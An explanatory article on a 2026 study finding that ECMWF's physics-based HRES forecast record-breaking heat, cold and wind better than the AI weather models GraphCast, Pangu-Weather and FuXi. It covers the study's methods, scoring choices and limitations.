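# AI weather models and record-breaking extremes: the 2026 Geneva–KIT study and the evidence around it

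## Weather forecasts from equations and from neural networks

Physics-based weather models, the older kind, step the equations of atmospheric physics forward in time, while AI weather models are neural networks trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* on 29 April 2026, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The study tested forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020 that broke the records in the 1979–2017 data. The AI models forecast these extremes too weakly and too rarely, with larger errors than HRES in nearly every comparison. Zhongwei Zhang of the Karlsruhe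 Institute of Technology (KIT) and Sebastian Engelke of the University of Geneva led the work, with Erich Fischer and Jakob Zscheischler. The four had already reported the result in a preprint of 21 August 2025, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Researchers have since disputed how to interpret it. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) scored 2020 forecasts from the same four models by another method, and GraphCast and FuXi outperformed HRES on extremes in most settings.

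### From observations to a physics-based forecast

A forecast needs a starting state, meaning the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at many heights over the whole globe at one moment. Satellites, aircraft, ground stations, ships and balloons make millions of observations a day, but these can't supply the full state alone because they are unevenly distributed and contain errors, according to ECMWF's *20 years of 4D-Var*. So ECMWF begins with a short forecast from a few hours earlier, which has a value at every point, and adjusts it until it agrees closely with the new observations, allowing for the errors in both. Meteorologists call this process data assimilation and its result the analysis. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the subject, the centre has used the same basic method since 1997, in which a computer repeatedly alters the starting conditions of a short forecast, in ways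 that respect physical laws, until the forecast fits observations spread over space and time.

In the second step, the model produces the forecast. It divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations to calculate how fast wind, temperature and humidity are changing at each point. It applies those rates over a few minutes to get a new state, then repeats the calculation. For an older version of its model, with points 16 km apart, ECMWF recommended a step of ten minutes, or 1,440 steps for a ten-day forecast. Clouds, turbulence and radiation involve processes too small for the grid, so ECMWF estimates their combined effect on temperature, moisture and wind. Both these estimates and mistakes in the starting state cause forecast errors.

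HRES forecast up to ten days ahead on a 0.1-degree grid (about 9 km) with 137 vertical levels. According to the *IFS* page of the German climate computing centre DKRZ, ECMWF's 9 km grid has 6,599,680 columns of air, so each step updates some 900 million points. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) put a 15-day run at this resolution at about 52 minutes on 64 computers with 128 processor cores each. Their paper, *WeatherBench 2*, describes the public benchmark that supplied the forecasts for the 2026 study.

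The atmosphere is also chaotic, so a small difference at the start can grow into a large one some days later. A single run can't show how much the outcome depends on such differences, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble of its Integrated Forecasting System, called the IFS ensemble. One member, the control, starts from the best available analysis. Fifty others start from slightly altered conditions and use slightly altered model physics. In 2020 the ensemble ran at 0.2 degrees, coarser than HRES, and reached 15 days. ECMWF raised its resolution to 9 km in June 2023, which left little reason to keep a separate high-resolution run. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) explain in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* that HRES and the ensemble control had already become identical by the upgrade before last. ECMWF removed the duplicate on 12 May 2026, and its user guide, *Medium Range Ensemble* (ECMWF, 2026),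 now lists "HRES" as obsolete. The study uses the HRES forecasts that ECMWF issued in 2018 and 2020.

### Training a network on past weather

Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. ECMWF produced it by running data assimilation over historical observations back to 1940, using the version of its forecasting system that was in service in 2016. ERA5 describes the atmosphere hourly on a grid of 0.25 degrees, roughly 30 km. Its values come from a physics-based model that is repeatedly corrected with observations, not directly from measurements. They are more accurate for some variables than for others, and are known to be less reliable for rainfall.

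During training, the network receives the ERA5 state for, say, noon on a day in 1995 and predicts the state for 18:00. The training program compares the prediction with the ERA5 state for 18:00 and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. It repeats this for other dates, without using the equations of motion at any point. FuXi's training set held 54,020 such samples from 37 years.

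A network with a six-hour step predicts the weather only six hours ahead, so forecasters feed its output back in as the next input to reach further. Two passes produce a 12-hour forecast, and forty produce a ten-day forecast. The lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it predicts. Each pass adds its own error to the errors already in the input, and after many passes the input may no longer resemble anything in the training data. The three models in the study handle this problem differently.

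GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a graph neural network that passes information along the links of a mesh laid over the globe. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, represent the state of the weather as 227 numbers at each of about a million grid points: five for the surface and six for each of 37 heights. The model takes in the current state and the one six hours before. It condenses them onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes with short and long links, exchanges information along those links in 16 rounds, and converts the result into a change to the latest state. Lam and colleagues first trained it on single steps, then on chains of up to 12 steps, or three days, to penalise errors that build up. A ten-day forecast takes under a minute on one specialised chip.

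*Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a Huawei model that reduces the number of runs needed for a forecast. The model uses transformers, networks in which each part of the input draws on other parts according to learned weights, and treats the atmosphere as three-dimensional, with height as one dimension. It has four separate networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combines them to reach the target time in the fewest steps. A week-long forecast takes seven runs of the 24-hour network instead of 168 runs of the one-hour network, and a 23-hour forecast takes three 6-hour steps, one 3-hour step and two 1-hour steps.

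FuXi, developed at Fudan University in Shanghai, uses separate networks for different lead times. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *FuXi*, argue that no single network does best at both short and long range, because training on longer sequences of forecast steps makes the later days more accurate but the earlier ones less so. They fine-tuned three copies of a transformer, one each for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. Each copy makes 20 six-hour steps, and the next starts from its last output.

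None of the three models replaces data assimilation. Each needs a complete gridded state to start from, which a physics-based system produces. The main benchmark forecasts start from ERA5, and real-time forecasts start from ECMWF's current analysis. The same goes for newer models. Chevallier and colleagues list the same operational analysis as the starting point for both the physics-based system and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI weather model. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on an exception, a network that forecasts directly from observations, but this is still at the research stage.

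*Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes GraphCast and Pangu-Weather as first-generation models that are increasingly out of date. ECMWF stopped running them in real time in May 2026.

### Measuring the error

Two numbers recur in what follows. The bias is the average of forecast minus truth, and its sign shows whether forecasts run too high or too low. The root mean square error, or RMSE, measures the typical size of the error whatever its direction:

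RMSE = √( average of (forecast − truth)² )

If a model forecasts 31, 29, 32 and 33 °C for four days and the temperatures turn out to be 30, 30, 35 and 38 °C, the errors are +1, −1, −3 and −5. Their average, the bias, is −2 °C, so the forecasts were too cool on average. The squared errors are 1, 1, 9 and 25, which average 9, and the square root of that average, the RMSE, is 3 °C. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the five-degree error accounts for 25 of the 36 in the first model's sum of squares. A second model with errors of +3, −3, +3 and −3 has the same RMSE but no bias. Global scores also weight each grid cell by its area, since cells shrink toward the poles. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) gives an example from a continental interior, where errors tend to be large, with an RMSE of 2.74 °C five days ahead.

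Scoring forecasts also requires a definition of "truth", because nobody has a perfect record of the weather at every grid point. Researchers usually score AI models against ERA5, the same data they used to train them. HRES starts from a slightly different state than ERA5, so scoring it against ERA5 would count an error at the very start of the forecast. Lam and colleagues therefore scored HRES against HRES-fc0, a dataset they built from the starting states of successive HRES forecasts. For example, they would compare a forecast for noon on 10 July with the starting state of the HRES forecast that began at that time.

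Another difference is that ERA5's states for 00:00 and 12:00 UTC use observations from up to nine hours afterwards, while HRES uses those from only the first three hours because it has to go out on time. This gives an AI model that starts from ERA5 at those hours a small advantage. Rasp and colleagues cite a difference of up to 5% in GraphCast's RMSE between starting times with the longer and the shorter span of later observations.

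### Why squared error favours the average

Imagine a day for which the starting state leaves two outcomes equally likely. A front arrives and the afternoon reaches 30 °C, or it stalls and the afternoon reaches 40 °C. If a model forecasts the value f, its expected squared error is

½(f − 30)² + ½(f − 40)² = (f − 35)² + 25

The expected squared error is smallest at f = 35, where it is 25. A forecast of 30 or 40 is right half the time and ten degrees off the other half, so its expected squared error is 50. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore move toward 35 °C, a temperature that will not occur. In general, the mean of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, minimises expected squared error. With odds of nine to one in favour of 30 °C, the best forecast is 31 °C, which barely reflects the possibility of 40 °C.

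Over many such days, a constant forecast of 35 °C has no bias, because it is five degrees too high as often as it is five degrees too low. But on the days that reached 40 °C, it is always five degrees too low.

Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast on squared error made its maps blurrier at longer lead times, as the range of possible outcomes widens. Training on longer chains of steps encouraged the blurring. The equations in HRES do not cause this blurring. Zhang and colleagues describe training on squared error as common among deterministic AI models, which forecast a single value without probabilities.

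HRES is also deterministic, but its single value belongs to one physically possible course of the weather, which may turn out to be the wrong one. In the toy example, such a forecast would give 30 on some days and 40 on others. If it were right no more often than chance, its RMSE would be about 7.1 °C, against 5 °C for the constant 35, although only it would ever forecast 40. This is why Biegert and colleagues argue that RMSE arguably gives an unfair advantage to AI models trained on squared error. The same effect occurs without neural networks. When Rasp and colleagues averaged the 50 altered members of the IFS ensemble, the average had a lower RMSE than HRES at longer lead times, even though such an average is not a realistic forecast.

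To check how much of GraphCast's lead over HRES comes from blurring, Lam and colleagues applied the best possible blur to both models. Most of GraphCast's advantage on average scores remained. It beat HRES on 88.0% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, compared with 90.3% before blurring.

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes with probabilities, instead of a single value such as 30, 35 or 40 °C. The probabilities usually come from counting ensemble members. If 25 of 50 runs come out near 40 °C, the chance of a very hot day is about one half. Forecasters can check these probabilities over many cases. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting, when a reliable system gives a 70% chance of passing some temperature, the temperature passes it in 70% of those cases. Developers have since built probabilistic AI models, which they train to match the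 whole spread of outcomes instead of the mean.

### Good averages and rare events

AI weather models now often beat physics-based models on average scores. According to KIT's press release for the study, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), AI models often match or exceed the accuracy of physics-based models in average conditions. Zhang and colleagues found the same for most of their models when they scored all the weather of 2020. In *Scale-dependent analysis of the accuracy-activity trade-off in AI weather forecasts*, Seegebrecht, Wahl and colleagues (2026) write that AI models are frequently reported to outperform physics-based ones on selected scores. At ECMWF, the May 2026 version of AIFS forecast ocean waves substantially better than the centre's upgraded physics-based model. But Magnusson, in slides for ECMWF, writes that AIFS forecasts the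 large-scale flow very skilfully but misses the magnitude of some types of extreme weather.

A model can have the lowest average error and still do worse on extremes, because extremes are rare and hardly affect the average. Suppose two models each make a thousand forecasts, one of them for a day of record heat. Model A is wrong by 2 °C every time, so its root-mean-square error (RMSE) is 2 °C. Model B is wrong by 1.9 °C on the 999 ordinary days and by 10 °C on the record day. Its RMSE is about 1.93 °C, so it ranks ahead of Model A.

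## How the study selected its record-breaking events

Since a record day hardly affects a yearly average, Zhang and colleagues scored record days separately. Earlier evaluations of AI models on extremes mostly defined an extreme by a percentage. Lam and colleagues, for example, tested GraphCast on the top 2% of temperatures for each place, time of day and month. A cut-off like this captures mainly moderate extremes, and the training data contain many similar days. Zhang and colleagues wanted only values more extreme than any in the training years.

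### The definition of a record

The study covers temperature two metres above the ground and wind speed at ten metres. For each grid cell s and calendar month m, the record is the largest ERA5 value from that month in 1979–2017:

r(s, m) = max { x(s, t) : t in month m, 1979–2017 }

Here x(s, t) is the value at cell s and time t. ERA5 values at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC go into the record, so a 30-day month supplies 39 × 30 × 4 = 4,680 of them. A record-breaking event is a cell and a time in the test year for which

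x(s, t) > r(s, m(t))

where m(t) is the month containing t. The test times are 00 and 12 UTC only. For cold, the minimum replaces the maximum and an event is a value below it. The margin between x and r is the record exceedance.

Each record is for one grid cell and one calendar month. A temperature of 33 °C can break a cell's April record even if the same cell reaches 35 °C every July, and it may be common a few hundred kilometres to the south. A record-breaking event is therefore outside the training range for its cell and month, but it may still be within the range of the training data as a whole.

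The records also stay fixed after 2017. If a cell's August record stood at 41 °C and August 2018 brought 42 °C, a reading of 41.5 °C in August 2020 still counts as record-breaking. Zhang and colleagues fixed the records because nobody retrains the models during the test period, so a record in 2018 can't improve a forecast for 2020. Fixed records also mean that a heatwave above the old record on three afternoons produces three events in the same cell.

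The study illustrates the rule with a cell at latitude 37.5, longitude −121, in California's Central Valley near Modesto. A plot compares the cell's temperatures during 2020 with the highest and lowest values for each month, and some of the August temperatures exceed the August maximum. In summer, 00 UTC is 5 p.m. there, so one of the two test times falls in the heat of the day.

Another plot shows August temperature against August wind speed at this cell. The highest and lowest values of 1979–2017 form a rectangle, and the record-breaking events of 2020 lie outside it. Zhang and colleagues also drew the convex hull of the training points, the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. A hot and windy afternoon could fall inside the rectangle but outside the hull if neither value is a record but the combination is new. The study does not count such cases as record-breaking. The rectangle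 is the stricter test, since every point outside it is also outside the hull. Computing the hull is impractical with many variables, and Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new data would then very probably fall outside it. The hull would therefore do little to separate unprecedented weather from ordinary weather.

### How rare the events are

For 2020 the rule gives 162,751 heat events, 32,991 cold events and 53,345 wind events. They come from 244,450 cells in which land covers more than half the area. Zhang and colleagues left out everything south of 60°S because some AI models behaved erratically there. The year had 366 days with two test times each, which makes

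244,450 × 732 ≈ 178.9 million

combinations of cell and time. Heat events account for about 0.09% of them, or one in 1,100. The share is about 0.03% for wind and 0.02% for cold.

*Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) sets out the statistics of how often records would occur by chance. If the climate does not change and the years are independent, each of n yearly values is equally likely to be the largest, so the last has a 1/n chance of setting a record, whatever their distribution. For example, the highest August temperatures at one cell in each year from 1979 to 2017 and in 2020 make 40 values, so the chance that 2020 sets a record is 1/40, or 2.5%.

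In an unchanging climate, hot and cold records would each have a 1/40 chance of occurring in a given cell and calendar month. The 244,450 cells have 2,933,400 combinations of cell and month in a year, so about 73,000 would have a record of each kind. One event in each of those would amount to 0.04% of cell-times. The heat count is more than twice 73,000, and the cold count is less than half. The comparison is rough, because one heatwave can produce several events in the same cell and month, while some records fall at 06 or 18 UTC, outside the test times. Still, 2020 had five heat events for every cold one.

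Warming is the obvious reason. For values that follow a normal distribution around a steady trend, Fischer and colleagues give the approximation

Pr(record) ≈ 1/n + (ν/σ) × (2√π / e²) × √( ln( n² / 8π ) )

where ν is the trend per year and σ the standard deviation from year to year. With n = 40, the added term is about 0.98 × ν/σ. Suppose a cell's August maximum rises by 0.03 °C a year and varies by 1.5 °C from year to year. Then ν/σ is 0.02, and the chance of a record goes from 2.5% to about 4.5%. Fischer and colleagues found that all-time daily heat records on land were more than four times as frequent in 2016–2024 as in a climate without warming, and all-time cold records about half as frequent.

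### ERA5 and HRES-fc0 as the truth

In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues selected the record-breaking events from ERA5. They scored GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0 at the same grid cells and times. Scoring HRES against ERA5 would mainly have distorted the early part of its forecasts, but Rasp and colleagues found that a difference remains at longer lead times for two-metre temperature, probably because of a bias between the two datasets.

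Choosing the events from only one dataset can make another, equally accurate dataset look too mild. Suppose the old record is 40 °C and the true temperature is 39.5 °C at 100 cells. ERA5 is one degree too high at half of them and one degree too low at the rest, and HRES-fc0 has errors of the same size that are unrelated to ERA5's. ERA5 then shows a record of 40.5 °C at 50 cells. HRES-fc0 shows 40.5 °C at half of those cells and 38.5 °C at the other half, so its average there is 39.5 °C, a degree milder than ERA5. Choosing the cells from HRES-fc0 instead would make ERA5 look milder.

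Zhang and colleagues found that HRES-fc0 had slightly less intense heat and cold than ERA5 at the records selected from ERA5, but more intense heat and cold at those selected from HRES-fc0. They suggest that selection could explain the difference. This probably favours HRES slightly in the main comparison, because the AI models have to reach values that were selected for being extreme, while the HRES-fc0 values at the same points are milder.

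The study's second comparison removes this imbalance. It uses the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from ECMWF's operational analysis, as HRES does. The events are the cells and times at which HRES-fc0 breaks the 1979–2017 record, and HRES-fc0 is the truth for all the models. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) describes this arrangement, in which the same dataset supplies both the starting state and the truth, as the cleanest. HRES again had smaller errors than the AI models.

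This arrangement also has a weakness. It yields 170,136 heat events, which is within 5% of the ERA5 count, but its 109,155 cold events are more than three times the ERA5 count and its 338,235 wind events more than six times. The old records still come from ERA5 because HRES has run on its 9 km grid only since 2016 and has no comparable 39-year archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that HRES's finer grid may produce the extra events. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023), a case study of Storm Ciarán, gives a reason to expect this: ECMWF's operational analysis should contain smaller and stronger weather features than ERA5, even after conversion to the same 0.25-degree grid.

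Many of the 338,235 wind events may therefore not be unprecedented, because ERA5 would have shown the same winds as weaker. This matters most for the operational Pangu-Weather, which was trained on ERA5 and not fine-tuned on HRES data. Its winds could be weaker than those in HRES-fc0 simply because ERA5's are. The operational comparison is more convincing for heat, where the two counts nearly agree.

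Biegert and colleagues instead scored all the models, including HRES, against ERA5. They then repeated part of the work against ECMWF's operational analysis and got broadly consistent results. According to Google Research's *FAQ* for WeatherBench 2, both datasets give reasonable estimates of temperature and wind near the ground, but can differ more from weather stations in mountainous terrain. Zhang and colleagues left a test against station data to future work.

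### Start times and calendar months

The AI forecasts in WeatherBench 2 start only at 00 and 12 UTC, and all lead times in the main results are multiples of 12 hours, so these forecasts are also for 00 or 12 UTC. HRES also has forecasts that start at 06 and 18 UTC, but they reach only 3.75 days ahead.

At these start times, the AI models benefit from later observations in ERA5 that are not available to HRES. Lam and colleagues avoided this by starting GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC, when ERA5 also includes observations from only three hours ahead. Zhang and colleagues left HRES at this disadvantage and point out that it strengthens their result, because HRES still did better. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) cites Lam and colleagues' tests as showing that the effect is smallest at long lead times.

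Calendar months are a crude way to group dates because typical temperatures change within a month. In the northern spring, the end of April is usually warmer than the beginning, so a hot 30 April has mostly cooler days to exceed. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a running window, which takes the record for each date from that date and the 15 days on either side in 1979–2017. For 30 April, the window reaches into mid-May and usually gives a higher temperature to beat. This method found 90,471 heat records and 18,054 cold records in 2020, each about 45% fewer than under the monthly rule, and about 70% of them also broke the monthly record. The change of season within a month probably explains much of the drop. The ranking of the models stayed similar, so it does not depend on where the months are divided.

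### Limits of the event set

The study covers 2018 and 2020 because WeatherBench 2 has GraphCast forecasts for only those two years. FuXi forecasts are available only for 2020. Conditions shifted from La Niña towards El Niño in 2018 and from El Niño towards La Niña in 2020, which strongly affects where temperature records occur, especially in the tropics. More recent years would supply more heat records. Fischer (2025) reports in *How climate change is fuelling record-breaking extreme weather* that all-time heat records on land occurred 5.5 times as often in 2023 as they would in an unchanging climate, and 6.2 times as often in 2024.

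Zhang and colleagues excluded rainfall because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases and depends heavily on resolution. A more basic reason for caution, according to Google Research, is that neither ERA5 nor the operational analysis takes in rainfall measurements directly, so their rainfall largely reflects the output of the underlying physics-based model. In an interview about the study for Tandon's (2026) *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University called extreme rainfall an important area for future research.

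The large counts also overstate how many separate weather events the study contains. At 45 degrees latitude, a grid cell measures about 28 by 20 km, so a heatwave that breaks records across an area of 1,000 by 1,000 km covers about 1,800 cells. If it broke records in all of them on three afternoons, it would count as about 5,500 events. Thirty such heatwaves would account for the whole 2020 heat total. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one extreme can appear many times in neighbouring cells. They ran a check that kept only the largest exceedance in each cell and month, which removes repeats in the same cell within a month but still counts neighbouring cells separately. Their 95% confidence bands narrow with the square root of the number of events, so they are probably too narrow where many neighbouring cells share the same forecast error.

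The main set has few or no events in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia. The test times, 00 and 12 UTC, probably account for much of this. In central Brazil, they fall in the evening and morning, but the monthly heat record usually comes from 18 UTC, in mid-afternoon. To count as an event, a morning or evening would have to be hotter than the hottest afternoon in 39 years. In Southeast Asia and eastern Australia, 06 UTC falls in the afternoon. When Zhang and colleagues tested lead times of 6 hours, 18 hours and so on, which end at 06 or 18 UTC, more events appeared in these regions. HRES still did better at almost all lead times.

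GraphCast's training years do not quite fit the definition either. Lam and colleagues trained a separate version for each test year, and the version used for 2020 was trained on data through 2019. Some of the 2020 "records" may therefore be lower than 2018 or 2019 values in its training data. In an unchanging climate, this would be true of about one in 21 of the cells and months with a new high, because adding two years to the comparison period lowers the chance of a record from 1/40 to 1/42. Warming probably makes the share larger for heat.

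The operational GraphCast is a clearer exception. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind fine-tuned it on HRES data for 2016–2021, so its training data included the extremes of the test year, 2020. Any advantage from this would go to GraphCast, so it can't explain why HRES had smaller errors.

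## How the AI models compared with HRES on those records

The AI models mostly did better than HRES on ordinary weather. Zhang and colleagues first scored every 2020 forecast for the test times over land. GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for two-metre temperature at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models beat HRES for ten-metre wind at nearly every lead time.

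On the record-breaking events, the order reversed, and HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days, though HRES generally stayed ahead.

The paper plots these results as curves, with no table of values, so the chart scales give only a rough idea of the errors. (A difference of one kelvin, K, equals a difference of 1 °C.) The scales run up to about 4 K and 1.8 m/s over ten days for all weather, and up to about 8 K for record heat, 10 K for record cold and 7 m/s for record wind. The top of each scale reflects whichever model did worst.

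One would expect a single physics-based run's lead to shrink as forecasts reach further ahead. In the earlier example with outcomes of 30 and 40 °C, the smoothed forecast of 35 °C is five degrees off on days that reach 40 °C. A model that forecasts either 30 or 40 °C beats it on those days only if it picks 40 °C more than three-quarters of the time. A good model may manage that two days ahead but is unlikely to ten days ahead.

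### Errors grow with the size of the record

Across all 2020 weather, the models' biases were small, within about 0.3 K for temperature. GraphCast's forecasts were slightly too cold, as were those of HRES and Pangu-Weather at long lead times, though by less. FuXi's were too warm after day seven. All four models slightly underestimated wind speed.

On the records, the AI models had much larger biases, all towards milder weather. Their forecasts were generally too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. The charts of bias over ten days run to about −6 K for heat, +8 K for cold and −6 m/s for wind. A map of GraphCast's two-day forecasts shows that it underpredicted heat records in the tropics, subtropics and higher latitudes, although different weather causes the heat in each region. On the map for HRES, warm and cool errors are more evenly mixed.

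Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the errors depend on the record exceedance. They kept only the events that passed the old record by at least a given margin, calculated the RMSE and bias, and repeated this for margins up to about 6 K or 6 m/s. Two days ahead, the errors of all three AI models grew almost linearly with the margin, and most of the growth came from bias. The two measures are linked by

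RMSE² = bias² + (standard deviation of the errors)²

so if the bias is nearly as large as the RMSE, almost all the errors go in the same direction. For the largest margins, the heat charts run to an RMSE of about 5 K and a bias of about −5 K. For cold, both run to about 10 K, and for wind to 14 m/s and −12 m/s. The cold records were hard even at very short range: the chart for forecasts 12 hours ahead runs to an RMSE of about 8 K.

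According to Zhang and colleagues, the AI models behave as if a soft cap held their forecasts near some local value. A model that could never forecast more than an old record of 40 °C would be at least one degree too low on a day that reached 41 °C and at least four degrees too low at 44 °C, so its bias would grow by a degree for every degree above the record. A soft cap lets the forecast rise a little further, but by less than the actual temperature. The heat results fit this description. A bias of about −5 K for events some 6 K above the old record suggests that even the worst model's forecasts reached or slightly passed that record on average.

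HRES performed better than the AI models on records with large margins. Its error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. It tended to underestimate the larger heat and wind records, but by far less than the AI models did. Bias was not the main source of its errors, particularly for cold and wind.

Any imperfect forecast would show some of this slope, because selecting the most extreme outcomes tends to select days when the weather was more extreme than forecast. This effect grows with the margin. It applies to HRES too, so the informative result is how much less HRES's errors grew than the AI models' errors. Choosing events from ERA5 slightly favours HRES, but the pattern also appeared in the operational comparison, which evaluates all models against the same reference data.

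That support comes from the RMSE charts. Some of the bias charts in the 2025 preprint by Zhang and colleagues can't be right. For operational wind forecasts two days ahead, the bias reaches about −120 m/s, while the RMSE for the same events reaches only about 10 m/s. An average error can't be larger in magnitude than the RMSE, so those charts probably contain a calculation or scaling mistake. The 2018 heat charts have the same problem.

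### How often the models forecast a record

A warning may depend less on the exact temperature than on whether the forecast passes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted how often each model forecast a value beyond the old record. The AI models forecast fewer records than ERA5 contains. HRES forecast about as many as HRES-fc0 contains, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

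The number of records Pangu-Weather forecasts rises and falls as the lead time increases because the model uses different networks for different lead times. A 36-hour forecast uses both the six-hour and 24-hour networks, while a 48-hour forecast uses only the 24-hour one.

A model can forecast the right number of records and still put them on the wrong days. Two ratios measure this:

precision = correct record forecasts / all record forecasts

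recall = correct record forecasts / all records that occurred

Suppose 100 records occur. One model forecasts 90 records and gets 60 right, for a precision of 67% and a recall of 60%. Another forecasts 30 and gets 24 right, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 24%. The second model raises fewer false alarms but misses 76 of the 100 records.

The second model might still recognise record days well and simply run too cool. If it forecast 39 °C whenever the temperature was about to reach 41 °C, with an old record of 40 °C, a user could add two degrees and catch those records. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues shifted each forecast by a multiple of its standard deviation:

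scaled forecast = forecast + gain × standard deviation

They estimated the standard deviation from each model's own 2020 forecasts, separately for every grid cell, calendar month and lead time. The gain is the same everywhere. If the forecast is 38 °C, the standard deviation 3 °C and the old record 40 °C, a gain of 0.5 raises the forecast to 39.5 °C, still below the record, while a gain of 1 raises it to 41 °C, which counts as a new record. Because the shift is scaled by the standard deviation instead of being a fixed number of degrees, it is larger where temperatures vary more.

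Each gain produces one pair of precision and recall values, and gains from −1.5 to 1.5 trace out a curve. For heat and wind, a higher gain catches more records but usually produces more false alarms. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi for all three kinds of record and at every lead time tested. Raising all of an AI model's forecasts by a common gain would therefore not have been enough to match HRES. For more moderate extremes, by contrast, Lam and colleagues had found that GraphCast outperformed HRES.

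The heat curves are the most trustworthy, because HRES-fc0, the dataset used as truth for HRES, contains far more cold and wind records than ERA5. High precision is easier to reach when records are common, since even random record forecasts are right as often as records occur. Many of the extra records also seem to come from lasting differences between the datasets. On the preprint's map of wind records in HRES-fc0, the highest category runs from 50 to 700 events per cell, out of 732 test times in the year. Where HRES-fc0 is above the old ERA5 record that often, HRES can correctly forecast a "record" on ordinary days. The cold and wind curves therefore probably overstate HRES's advantage.

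### Correlations and shared errors

Zhang and colleagues also turned every forecast and every true value into a 1 if it broke the record and a 0 if it did not, then calculated the correlation between the two series. A correlation of 1 means that the forecast records and the real ones coincide exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The preprint gives these values for forecasts two days ahead:

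| Model | Truth | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | HRES-fc0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GraphCast | ERA5 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Pangu-Weather | ERA5 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| FuXi | ERA5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GraphCast, operational | HRES-fc0 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Pangu-Weather, operational | HRES-fc0 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

HRES has the highest correlation in every column. For heat, its lead over GraphCast is about the same for either version of GraphCast. For cold, GraphCast's correlation rises from 0.41 to 0.57 in the operational version, which was fine-tuned on HRES data. The correlation for Pangu-Weather, which had no such fine-tuning, falls from 0.36 to 0.21. The cold scores thus seem to depend heavily on how well a model has learned the dataset used as truth. For wind, fine-tuning hardly helped GraphCast.

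The AI models also tend to make errors on the same events. For heat, the correlation between the record forecasts of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather is 0.61, higher than either model's correlation with ERA5. If their errors were unrelated, the correlation between the two forecasts would be the product of their correlations with the truth:

0.51 × 0.49 ≈ 0.25

The actual value is more than twice that. A forecaster who consults several of these models therefore gets less evidence than the same number of independent models would provide, including when they all forecast no record.

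Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI models may share biases from their common training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because HRES and the operational GraphCast also share errors. Their heat forecasts have a correlation of 0.47, compared with about 0.31 if their errors were unrelated. Both models start from ECMWF's analysis, so they inherit any mistakes in it. Some events are also probably hard for every model.

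### Checks on the result

The same pattern appeared in 2018, under different El Niño conditions, so the result is unlikely to depend on one unusual year. The 2018 test also avoids a complication with GraphCast, because the version used had trained only on data through 2017. FuXi's result depends on 2020 alone. Zhang and colleagues expect their finding to hold in later years because AI models tend to do worse further from their training period, though this applies only to models that are not retrained. Some direct evidence comes from *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that HRES generally had the lowest error on records observed in 2022, using a score that left out false alarms.

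Zhang and colleagues divided the 2020 events by season and climate zone. HRES kept its advantage across the seasons and from the tropics to the northern high latitudes, so no single season or zone produced the overall result. The size of the errors varied a lot, however. The error charts for heat records extend to about 4 K between 20°S and 20°N, 8 K further north and 12 K further south. The comparison barely covers South America, Southeast Asia and Australia.

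The additional forecasts for 06 and 18 UTC filled part of that gap without changing the ranking, so the result doesn't depend on testing only at 00 and 12 UTC.

A long heatwave can break the record in one cell many times. To see whether such repeats explained the result, Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest exceedance in each cell and month. HRES still had smaller errors at almost all lead times. But a single heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells, so this check gives little information about how many separate weather events support the result. The team also checked their confidence bands with a bootstrap of 1,000 random resamples, which gave similar bands. But an ordinary bootstrap treats neighbouring cells as independent, so it has the same limitation.

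HRES also had the lowest errors on the records in the operational comparison, so the use of different ground-truth datasets in the main comparison can't explain the whole gap between HRES and the AI models. Judging by the errors, the many extra cold and wind events in the operational comparison seem to have been less extreme. The cold chart goes up to only about 6 K, compared with 10 K in the main comparison, and the wind chart to 5 m/s, compared with 7 m/s.

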